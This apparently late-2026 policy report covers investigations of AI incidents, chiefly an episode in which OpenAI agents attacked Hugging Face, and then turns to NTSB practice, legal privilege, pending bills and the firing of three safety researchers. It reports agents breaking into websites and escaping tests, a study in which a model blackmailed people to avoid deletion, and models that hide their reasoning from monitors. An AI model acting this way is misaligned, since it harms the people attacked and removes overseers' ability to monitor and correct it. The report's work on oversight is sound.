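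Casar also pointed out that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. But anyone analysing so much material in six days would make mistakes, and readers know about the risk only because the investigators explained it. If politicians use such admissions to dismiss a report, the next investigators may admit less.

Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" from its own account, Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*. The investigators did not see that account before publication, and their statement about redactions doesn't apply to it, so readers have no outside assurance about what it leaves out.

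Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators any information and whether it had given them data about the German wiki. His office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) lists the questions and gives September 24 as the deadline for answers. The questions are useful because the investigators can describe what they received but may not know what else existed.

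OpenAI replied to the criticism that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication and would use what it learned to improve future investigations. It also invited them back twice when it could have let a weaker report go out. The investigators thanked OpenAI for making staff available during a busy period and said bringing outsiders in early was very valuable. Both sides have reason to call the arrangement a success, because OpenAI gains credibility and METR gains access.

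OpenAI has an interest in accepting tougher terms too. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust among the company's reasons for inviting outside assessors. People who think OpenAI controls the assessors won't trust it any more than before. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have let the investigators follow the evidence back to May with little legal or commercial risk, though it might have been embarrassed and the work would have taken longer.

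The new agreements may not reassure people inside OpenAI either. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report think the November terms make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three and accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, current employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

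### When the investigator is a law firm

A company can also hire a law firm to investigate an incident. The client, which is the company or sometimes a committee of its board, decides whether anyone else sees the results. Lawyers must keep their client's secrets, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a death, so a law firm that disagrees with its client's public account usually can't correct it.

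In return, the lawyers often see much more than a non-profit would. They can read executives' emails and interview staff whom the company has ordered to cooperate. Quinn Emanuel established how many people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, the kind of question that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood ruled out.

Employees should be careful in these interviews. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a company can claim legal privilege over what its employees tell its lawyers in an internal investigation. The privilege belongs to the company, not the employee, so lawyers usually warn employees at the start that they represent only the company and that the company may later give the interview to prosecutors.

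Legal privilege in the United States protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice. Under the work-product doctrine, it also protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protection covers the underlying facts. OpenAI's lawyers could refuse to hand over their memo about a transcript, but the transcript would not be privileged merely because the lawyers had read it.

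Legal privilege discourages publication because a company that reveals a confidential report may lose the right to withhold it from people who are suing. It may also have to hand over related notes and interviews. Most federal appeals courts hold that sharing a privileged report with a regulator also gives up that right, so a company that cooperates with one agency may have to give the report to plaintiffs. Companies often publish a summary instead, though even this can put some of the protection at risk. In 2024, OpenAI's board published a short summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal, not the full findings. Cruise, by contrast, published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report itself.

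Lawyers also hire technical experts, because few law firms can analyse a break-in themselves. Companies then claim that the experts' report is privileged. Courts have become sceptical of this claim when the company would have needed the same report anyway.

Capital One lost such a claim after a hacker stole data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do essentially the same work for the same pay but report to the lawyers. Capital One later gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accounting firm.

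In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing the bank, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The court found that Capital One had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if nobody had been expected to sue. The bank's earlier contract with Mandiant covered the same services, and it had first paid Mandiant from a budget for critical business needs, not legal costs.

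In 2017, hackers broke into the network of the law firm Clark Hill and published information about a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, who sued the firm. Clark Hill argued instead that it had run two separate investigations, one by its usual security company to get the business working again and another by the consultancy Duff & Phelps to help its lawyers prepare for litigation. It claimed privilege for the second.

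In January 2021, a federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, rejected Clark Hill's argument. He found no evidence that the firm's usual security company had produced a comparable report, so Clark Hill had evidently relied on Duff & Phelps to find out what had happened. Clark Hill had also shared the report with its managers, its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg ruled that the firm had wanted the consultants' security expertise rather than help with giving legal advice.

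A company can keep an investigation done for its lawyers private if it is separate from the company's ordinary investigation of the incident. After the retailer Target's data breach in 2013, one team from Verizon investigated for ordinary business purposes while another worked for Target's lawyers. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the second team's work, partly because the customers and banks suing Target could get the facts from the first team's work.

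These rulings have had the unfortunate side effect of discouraging written findings. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed security professionals and found that lawyers often tell consultants not to put recommendations in writing, or even not to produce a report. The company avoids creating evidence for a plaintiff, but its own engineers have less to learn from.

The rulings matter to OpenAI because it hired CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its lawyers. If CrowdStrike's findings mainly helped OpenAI repair its systems and write its public technical report, a court might treat them like Capital One's report. If OpenAI ran a separate investigation for ordinary business purposes, its claim to privilege would be stronger. Even if a court ordered OpenAI to hand over the findings, they would go only to the other side in the lawsuit, often on condition that they stay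 confidential, so the public might never read them.

Legal privilege also gives a company a reason to keep an invited investigator away from questions about staff conduct. If OpenAI had shown METR its lawyers' interviews about the warnings in May and June, California could have argued that OpenAI had given up the right to withhold those interviews. OpenAI hasn't said that this is why it limited the scope of METR's investigation.

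METR and Redwood's six drafts probably have weaker legal protection, because the investigators were not working for OpenAI's lawyers. California could ask a court for the drafts, including the excerpts and numbers that OpenAI removed, though a judge might restrict who could see any trade secrets. The drafts could be more useful to the state than the 1,300 transcripts, because anyone who obtained only the transcripts would have to repeat the reading, which cost METR and Redwood about $400,000 in computing.

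## How do public accident investigators handle company pressure and confidential evidence?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can order a company to hand over evidence, and no company can remove a finding from its reports. METR and Redwood had neither advantage at OpenAI. The Board still depends on manufacturers for expertise, keeps some evidence from the public and cannot make anyone follow its advice.

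The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They and their staff investigate civil air crashes in the United States and serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. They look for the probable cause and recommend changes, but they don't fine anyone or decide who should pay.

### From the crash to the final report

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. After a crash like this, a team of on-call specialists leaves for the scene within hours. The lead investigator divides the work among groups, each covering a subject such as engines, air traffic control or human performance.

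The Board can't employ experts on every aircraft, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to take part as "parties". These can include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part by right. The parties' specialists work in groups supervised by the Board's staff. A party can't send a lawyer or an insurer's representative, and victims' families can't be parties.

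Each party agrees in writing to share its findings and not to release investigative information without the Board's approval. The party's specialists may still pass information to colleagues who need it to prevent another accident, so a manufacturer can start repairing a faulty part at once.

Manufacturers and airlines expect lawsuits over the crash under investigation, which gives them a reason to steer the findings. RAND, a research organisation the Board had asked to review its work, warned about this conflict of interest in 1999. The parties check one another to some extent, because an airline has a strong reason to notice a manufacturer's mistakes.

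The Board's investigators brief families and then the press during the first days, but only on facts they have verified. After about 30 days the Board publishes a preliminary report, which describes the accident without naming a cause. If it finds a danger that needs immediate action, it issues urgent recommendations. In the Washington case the Board published both 41 days after the crash, on March 11. It asked the FAA to keep helicopters off part of a route near the airport when planes were using certain runways, and the FAA agreed the same day.

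Six months after the crash, the Board held a public hearing and opened the docket, an online file of factual reports, photographs and interview records. Its staff then analysed the evidence, and the members voted on the findings at a public meeting in January 2026. The Board usually holds this vote one to two years after an accident.

Companies can correct errors in the factual reports and propose their own findings and probable cause. The Board puts these proposals in the docket, where anyone can compare them with its conclusions. The companies don't help write the analysis or vote on it. If they disagree with the final report, they can ask the Board to reconsider, but only by presenting new evidence or showing that a finding is wrong. People who sue over a crash can use the facts the Board collected, but federal law bars them from using its conclusions as evidence, which gives companies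 less reason to dispute the report's wording.

The Board can't enforce its recommendations and relies on Congress or the FAA to act on them. Since 2008 it has urged that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots where nearby traffic is. This was still not a general requirement in February 2026, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, publicly accused House members of misrepresenting their bill as a response to its recommendations. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that she supported turning the Board's recommendations from the DC crash into law. She could criticise lawmakers openly because the Board doesn't need their permission to speak.

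### Tesla's removal in 2018

Walter Huang, 38, died on March 23, 2018, after his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The National Transportation Safety Board made Tesla a party to its investigation because the company had built the car and had engineers who could help.

Tesla then published two posts on its website and gave several statements to the media, according to Fortune (2018). On March 30 it said that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had been on, that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. On April 6 the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to remind him of the rules. A few days later Tesla issued another statement saying the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention to the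 road.

The NTSB (2018) revoked Tesla's party status on April 11 and explained why in a letter to Musk the next day. Tesla had released a statement about the crash without giving the Board notice, and the statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause. In a press release reprinted by Torque News, the Board said such statements often lead people to wrong assumptions about why a crash happened.

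Tesla said it had withdrawn from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of a fatal Model X crash. A timeline in Fortune (2018) quotes Tesla's explanation that "an agreement that prevents public release of information for over a year is unacceptable". Tesla also accused the Board of caring more about headlines than safety and of giving the media partial information itself. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reports that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt its removal.

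Tesla's explanation is hard to reconcile with its other statements and actions. According to Sumwalt's letter, Musk had said on April 6 that Tesla wanted to remain a party, and the company stayed a party to two other investigations, presumably under the same rules. But its complaint about the wait was reasonable, because the Board didn't adopt its final report until February 2020.

The preliminary report of June 2018 included facts that Tesla had left out. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. The car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, and it had accelerated from 62 to 71 miles per hour in the last three seconds. Tesla's March statement was accurate, but readers could easily have assumed that Huang had ignored a warning just before he died.

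In its final report, the Board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's system for checking that drivers were paying attention. Tesla had therefore been partly right about Huang but had not mentioned its own contribution.

When the Board removed Tesla from the investigation, the company lost its early access to the evidence but became free to say what it liked. Tesla could not stop the inquiry, because the Board could still demand data and reach its own conclusions. However, the Board could not make Tesla follow its recommendations, and Sumwalt complained in 2020 that Tesla had never replied to those from 2017, although five other carmakers had.

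In 2024, the Board chose a milder penalty for Boeing, which had discussed with journalists the investigation into a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The Board let Boeing remain a party to the investigation, which kept its engineers available, but stopped sharing investigative information with the company and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing.

### Evidence that stays confidential

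The Board never publishes cockpit sound recordings, which may capture the pilots' deaths. It publishes a transcript of the relevant parts, usually when it opens the docket, so the public can learn what the pilots said.

International rules protect a wider range of records. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, covers cockpit recordings and their transcripts, witness statements, medical information and draft reports. Investigators may include these records in a final report only where they are relevant to the analysis. They may not release them for other purposes unless a designated authority, such as a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations.

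England has applied the same idea to healthcare. Since October 2023, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body has had a legally protected "safe space" for what staff and patients tell it. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. The body can disclose protected material in a report if necessary, or to someone who can address a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone else who wants the material must usually persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the risk of deterring future witnesses. Someone investigating an AI incident who found a clinic's stolen passwords could use a similar exception for serious risks to warn the clinic.

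Supporters of this secrecy argue that people are more candid when their words can't be used to punish them. A nurse who expects a lawyer to read her statement may leave out a shortcut that everyone on the ward takes, and that shortcut may harm a later patient.

Some of the best evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting comes from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 to make aviation reports confidential and protect the people who filed them from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the following year, compared with about 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to confidentiality alone. The reports covered errors and near misses, and a pilot who has just survived a fatal crash may be harder to reassure.

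American practice suggests that investigators can manage with less secrecy. The NTSB routinely publishes interview records, and people still talk to it, partly because it can compel them to testify. Plaintiffs can't use its conclusions, which protects witnesses and companies while still letting the public read the report.

Confidentiality may mean that families never see the only first-hand account of how a relative died. The British charity Action against Medical Accidents opposed the safe space because it could deny patients information about their own treatment. Supporters answer that the safe space covers only what investigators collect, so the hospital's records remain available and its duty of candour still applies. Those protections help families less when a nurse has told investigators something that isn't in the records.

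Courts have sometimes released part of the confidential evidence and withheld the rest. After a vintage jet crashed at an air show in Shoreham, England, in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked for the pilot's statements to accident investigators and for film from cameras in the cockpit. In 2016 the High Court released the film but withheld the statements because it thought disclosing them would deter future witnesses from speaking freely. That concern didn't apply to the film, since the cameras would have recorded the same thing whether or not the pilot expected a court to release it.

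### What an AI investigator would need

On July 28, METR proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which agents defy human intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see what changes. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation, agreed a day later, gave METR and Redwood much less access.

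Investigators need to run the models because a transcript may not show why an agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on methods such investigators could use, distinguishes an agent that knew it was violating its user's wishes from one that had made a mistake. A simple filter might stop the mistaken agent from repeating its error, but an agent that knew could look for a way around it. The essay describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. When researchers removed one instruction from the prompt, which asked the model to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%, an effect they could not have measured from a single transcript.

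Crash investigators can take a flight recorder to their own laboratory, but a frontier model normally runs on its developer's computers. The NTSB has a similar problem with engines, which its staff often examine at the manufacturer's factory while the manufacturer's technicians take them apart. An AI investigator could likewise design the tests and watch the company run them. The investigator would need a legal right to make the company switch the model back on under security controls, since OpenAI had encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

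The power to demand evidence doesn't help investigators if the company hasn't kept it. In the Alaska Airlines case, Boeing could find no record of who had removed the panel at its factory, and it had already overwritten security footage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep logs of what agents do, documentation of how the system works and information about the agents' tools, and give them to investigators on request. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that investigators need copies of the files an agent was working with. Investigators may still be unable to reproduce an incident exactly, because the agent may have used live websites that have since changed.

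Some evidence may never exist in readable form. METR and Redwood relied heavily on agents' written reasoning to work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Blumenthal (2026) noted that OpenAI had described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers feared future investigations would be harder. A law requiring companies to keep transcripts wouldn't help much if the transcripts no longer included the agents' reasoning.

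A company can less easily use trade secrets to block disclosure by a public investigator than by one it invited. Federal law lets the NTSB receive trade secrets and publish them when necessary to protect health or safety, after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment. The company can argue for secrecy, but the Board decides whether to publish. Someone investigating an AI incident could often withhold the training method and still report that training had rewarded agents for cheating. If the method itself caused the incident, rivals would need enough detail to avoid the same mistake, and the developer would have good reason to object to publishing it.

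The Board publishes preliminary reports and urgent recommendations long before its final report. This matters for AI because a model could be out of use by the time a two-year investigation ended. If an AI board had followed the same timetable from July 21, when OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, its preliminary report would have been due around August 20, six days before METR and Redwood published theirs. Urgent recommendations could have come even earlier. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early reports to establish the basic facts.

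Finding qualified investigators may be harder. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to test powerful models before release. He said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this in its place, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A public body would have to recruit from the same small pool, probably at lower pay than the companies offer.

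A party system would let an AI accident investigator borrow engineers from the companies involved, but the developer may be the only party that understands its model. In July, Hugging Face could have helped check the developer's account, because it had its own logs of the attack. Engineers from rival companies would know what to ask about training, but the developer would not want to share the answers with them.

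An AI board would also have to decide which evidence to protect. Like a pilot, an engineer who ignored a warning may speak more freely if the interview stays confidential. Records of an agent's actions are more like the Shoreham cockpit film, because publishing them wouldn't make the agent disclose less.

Publishing a model's written reasoning is less straightforward. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and others that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide bad behaviour. A developer that expected embarrassing passages to appear in a public report might be tempted to train its models to write more innocent-looking reasoning, which would be less useful to the next investigator. The investigator could reduce that temptation by reading all the reasoning in private and publishing only the passages that support its findings, as Annex 13 requires for cockpit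 conversations.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not created a public investigator for AI incidents, and no other country appears to have one with powers like the NTSB's. The European Commission can demand documents and access to models under the AI Act, but it does so as a regulator, and the Act does not require it to publish an account of an incident. The NTSB can examine AI in a car or an aircraft, as it did in the Tesla case, but it has no authority to investigate an AI agent that breaks into a website.

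Two bills would create such a body in the United States. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* links the bill to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and to critics' complaint that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they investigate themselves. The president would appoint five members, with Senate approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymised reporting system for near misses.

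Markey's bill was a response to agents escaping their tests, but the board it would create might not have investigated any of the best-known cases, because it would concentrate on federal systems and critical infrastructure. The German wiki was neither, the Medicare portal belonged to a foreign government, and Hugging Face might not count as critical infrastructure.

On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no enforcement power and would not assign civil or criminal liability, and that the bill would set rules for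 access to information and the protection of sensitive material. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board could examine attacks linked to AI, but only after a majority of its members voted to open an investigation. Hugging Face is an American company, so the July attack would be a plausible candidate for investigation.

An earlier board in the same department shows the risk of housing an investigator there. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021, examined major hacks without subpoena power. Its harsh 2024 report on Microsoft's security showed that a board without legal force could still embarrass a powerful company. But in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. A board created by Congress would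 be harder to abolish, though a president might still dismiss its members. The law protects NTSB members from dismissal without cause, yet President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The Democrats then take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44, which is short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. It also reports that House Democrats disagree about whether to set up a special AI panel, because some incoming committee leaders want to protect their authority.

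Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats are already planning to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. From January, committees with Democratic majorities could subpoena OpenAI's records without a new law, including the incident logs that Greg Casar and his colleagues received only in part. But few committees have staff who can analyse thousands of transcripts, and their members can gain politically by embarrassing a company. An engineer who testified to a committee would also have far less protection than a witness gets from England's health investigators.

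## What should happen when information leaks?

California law may forbid an AI company from retaliating against an engineer who reports a danger to the state's Attorney General, but the company can usually dismiss an engineer who tells a journalist the same thing, even when the public needed to know. Journalists and investigators can use leaked information responsibly if they check it, protect its source and warn anyone in danger. The company is entitled to look for the source, but it can easily end up punishing its critics instead.

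### Four routes to the same fact

A leak is the release of confidential information without the holder's permission. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Information can also reach outsiders when a company authorises its staff to share it with an outside researcher, or when someone works it out from public evidence.

Suppose a developer is building a model that writes down very little of its reasoning, and an engineer there thinks this makes the model dangerous. Under US law, the consequences depend on how the information about its reasoning gets out.

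| Route | Example | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The engineer describes the design to a journalist | The company can usually dismiss the engineer, and may sue over the contract or trade secrets |
| Protected disclosure | The engineer tells California's Attorney General that the design creates a catastrophic risk | The company can't lawfully retaliate if the engineer works on such risks and has reasonable cause for the belief |
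| Authorised sharing | The company lets the engineer discuss the design with an outside evaluator | The engineer is safe within the limits the company set, and the evaluator must keep the agreed secrets |
| Independent discovery | A researcher who uses the released model notices how little reasoning it shows | The researcher owes the company no secrecy, and trade secret law allows independent discovery |

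An engineer's contract doesn't bind a journalist who receives leaked information. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. Someone who helps a source steal files can't rely on that ruling, and an invited investigator who has signed a confidentiality agreement probably can't either.

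A news story can combine public evidence with information from insiders. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the agents' posts on the German wiki by searching the open web. But the posts couldn't show when OpenAI's officials had learned of them, or whether lawyers had resisted an investigation. Reuters got its claims about both from people who knew about OpenAI's internal discussions. Any employee who talked to Reuters was risking their job, whereas OpenAI couldn't punish Von Arx and Byrd for reading a public website.

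### What the whistleblower laws cover

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

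An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that their report contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

The biggest gap is the high threshold for what counts as a catastrophic risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that this threshold is too high for dangers as uncertain as those from frontier AI. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers only employees, not contractors, and might also exclude a sales engineer who came across an incident.

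California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only when they report a suspected violation of law. Neither that law nor SB 53 would clearly have protected an OpenAI engineer who told Services Australia about its faulty portal in August. SB 53 doesn't list foreign agencies among the permitted recipients of reports, and it is uncertain whether a break-in that no human ordered violates the law.

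The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, who can report directly to a public authority. They only need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. An employee who told the authorities that OpenAI should have reported the wiki could keep this protection even if a court later decided that OpenAI had no such duty.

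Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. It does so if an authority fails to act in time, usually within three months, if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger, or if they expect the authority to retaliate or ignore the evidence. But the disclosure must concern a breach of EU law, and an engineer employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use the directive against an American company.

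US securities law protects people who report suspected fraud on investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies, so Anthropic's staff gained its protection when the company listed in November, while OpenAI's staff generally lack it. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers employees of private companies, but only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The act offers these whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. An engineer who knows about a dangerous agent would need to connect it to fraud on investors, perhaps by showing that the company had told them its agents were under control.

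An SEC rule also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people talking to the commission. But many agreements restrict what people can say to anyone else. In 2024, OpenAI asked the departing researcher Daniel Kokotajlo to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

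That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that whistleblower laws gave little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors and give them six years to bring a claim, but would pay no rewards. Companies could not force these disputes into private arbitration. As drafted, the bill protects reports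 to the government or within the company, so an employee who went to a newspaper would still be at risk.

The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in July because a motion to proceed won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. If Congress passes neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment before its term ends, supporters will have to start again. Democrats' plans for the new Congress include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues,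 so the proposal may well return.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On September 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI told employees that it was investigating the leak.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI's security team then questioned several employees and asked three of them, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the team named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear.

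About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints an October 9 note in which the company's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI has not said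 publicly what information they mishandled.

The three fired researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders and never received a written explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation and had voiced concern within OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him only that it objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was his job.

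Balesni had argued that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, who had written a similar one, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he says he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Greenblatt denies that he gave The Information any confidential material.

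Wang's case seems to have less to do with Greenblatt. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

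Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated a leak, looked at Signal chats and counted the use of Signal against at least some of the three researchers. Nobody has published evidence that any of them was the source for The Information, or that OpenAI dismissed them because of their views on safety. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons. Balesni himself said part of him hoped it was only a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

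The disappearing messages hurt both OpenAI and the researchers. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it does protect people if someone steals their phone. But OpenAI was facing inquiries about the Hugging Face attack, so it had good reason to want a permanent record of what its staff told an outside investigator. The deleted messages might also have cleared the researchers.

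SB 53 probably wouldn't protect anything the three told Greenblatt, because he worked for a non-profit, not the government. What they said inside OpenAI is more likely to be protected. Korbak says he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. If he sued and showed that he reasonably feared a catastrophic risk and that his warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. It might then have to reveal in court information it has not made public.

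Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Sam Altman on October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. OpenAI could reasonably refuse an unlimited promise, because "safety information" might include instructions for an attack or another company's passwords.

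A written rule on authorised sharing would be more useful. In their open letter, the three fired researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. They said they had followed the norms of the time and coordinated with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In October, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Employees can follow a rule like that without guessing what is allowed, but it would also stop them from showing METR a design that hides a model's reasoning, the danger Korbak and Balesni were most worried about.

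Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, which a clear rule might help to change.

### When a leak inquiry becomes a search for critics

Companies have good reasons to investigate leaks. A leak can expose an unrepaired flaw or tell one witness what another has said, and a company that can't keep secrets will share less with outside investigators. Spying is also a concern. The Free Press Journal reported that police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's sensitive meetings.

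Employees who worry about safety also tend to talk to outsiders who share that worry. If investigators begin with the employees who message such outsiders, most of their suspects will be critics, whoever leaked the information. The habits they find may also be weak evidence. Suppose investigators think there is a 1% chance that a particular employee is the leaker, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages but so do 60% of innocent staff. Learning that this employee uses them should raise the estimate only to about 1.5%.

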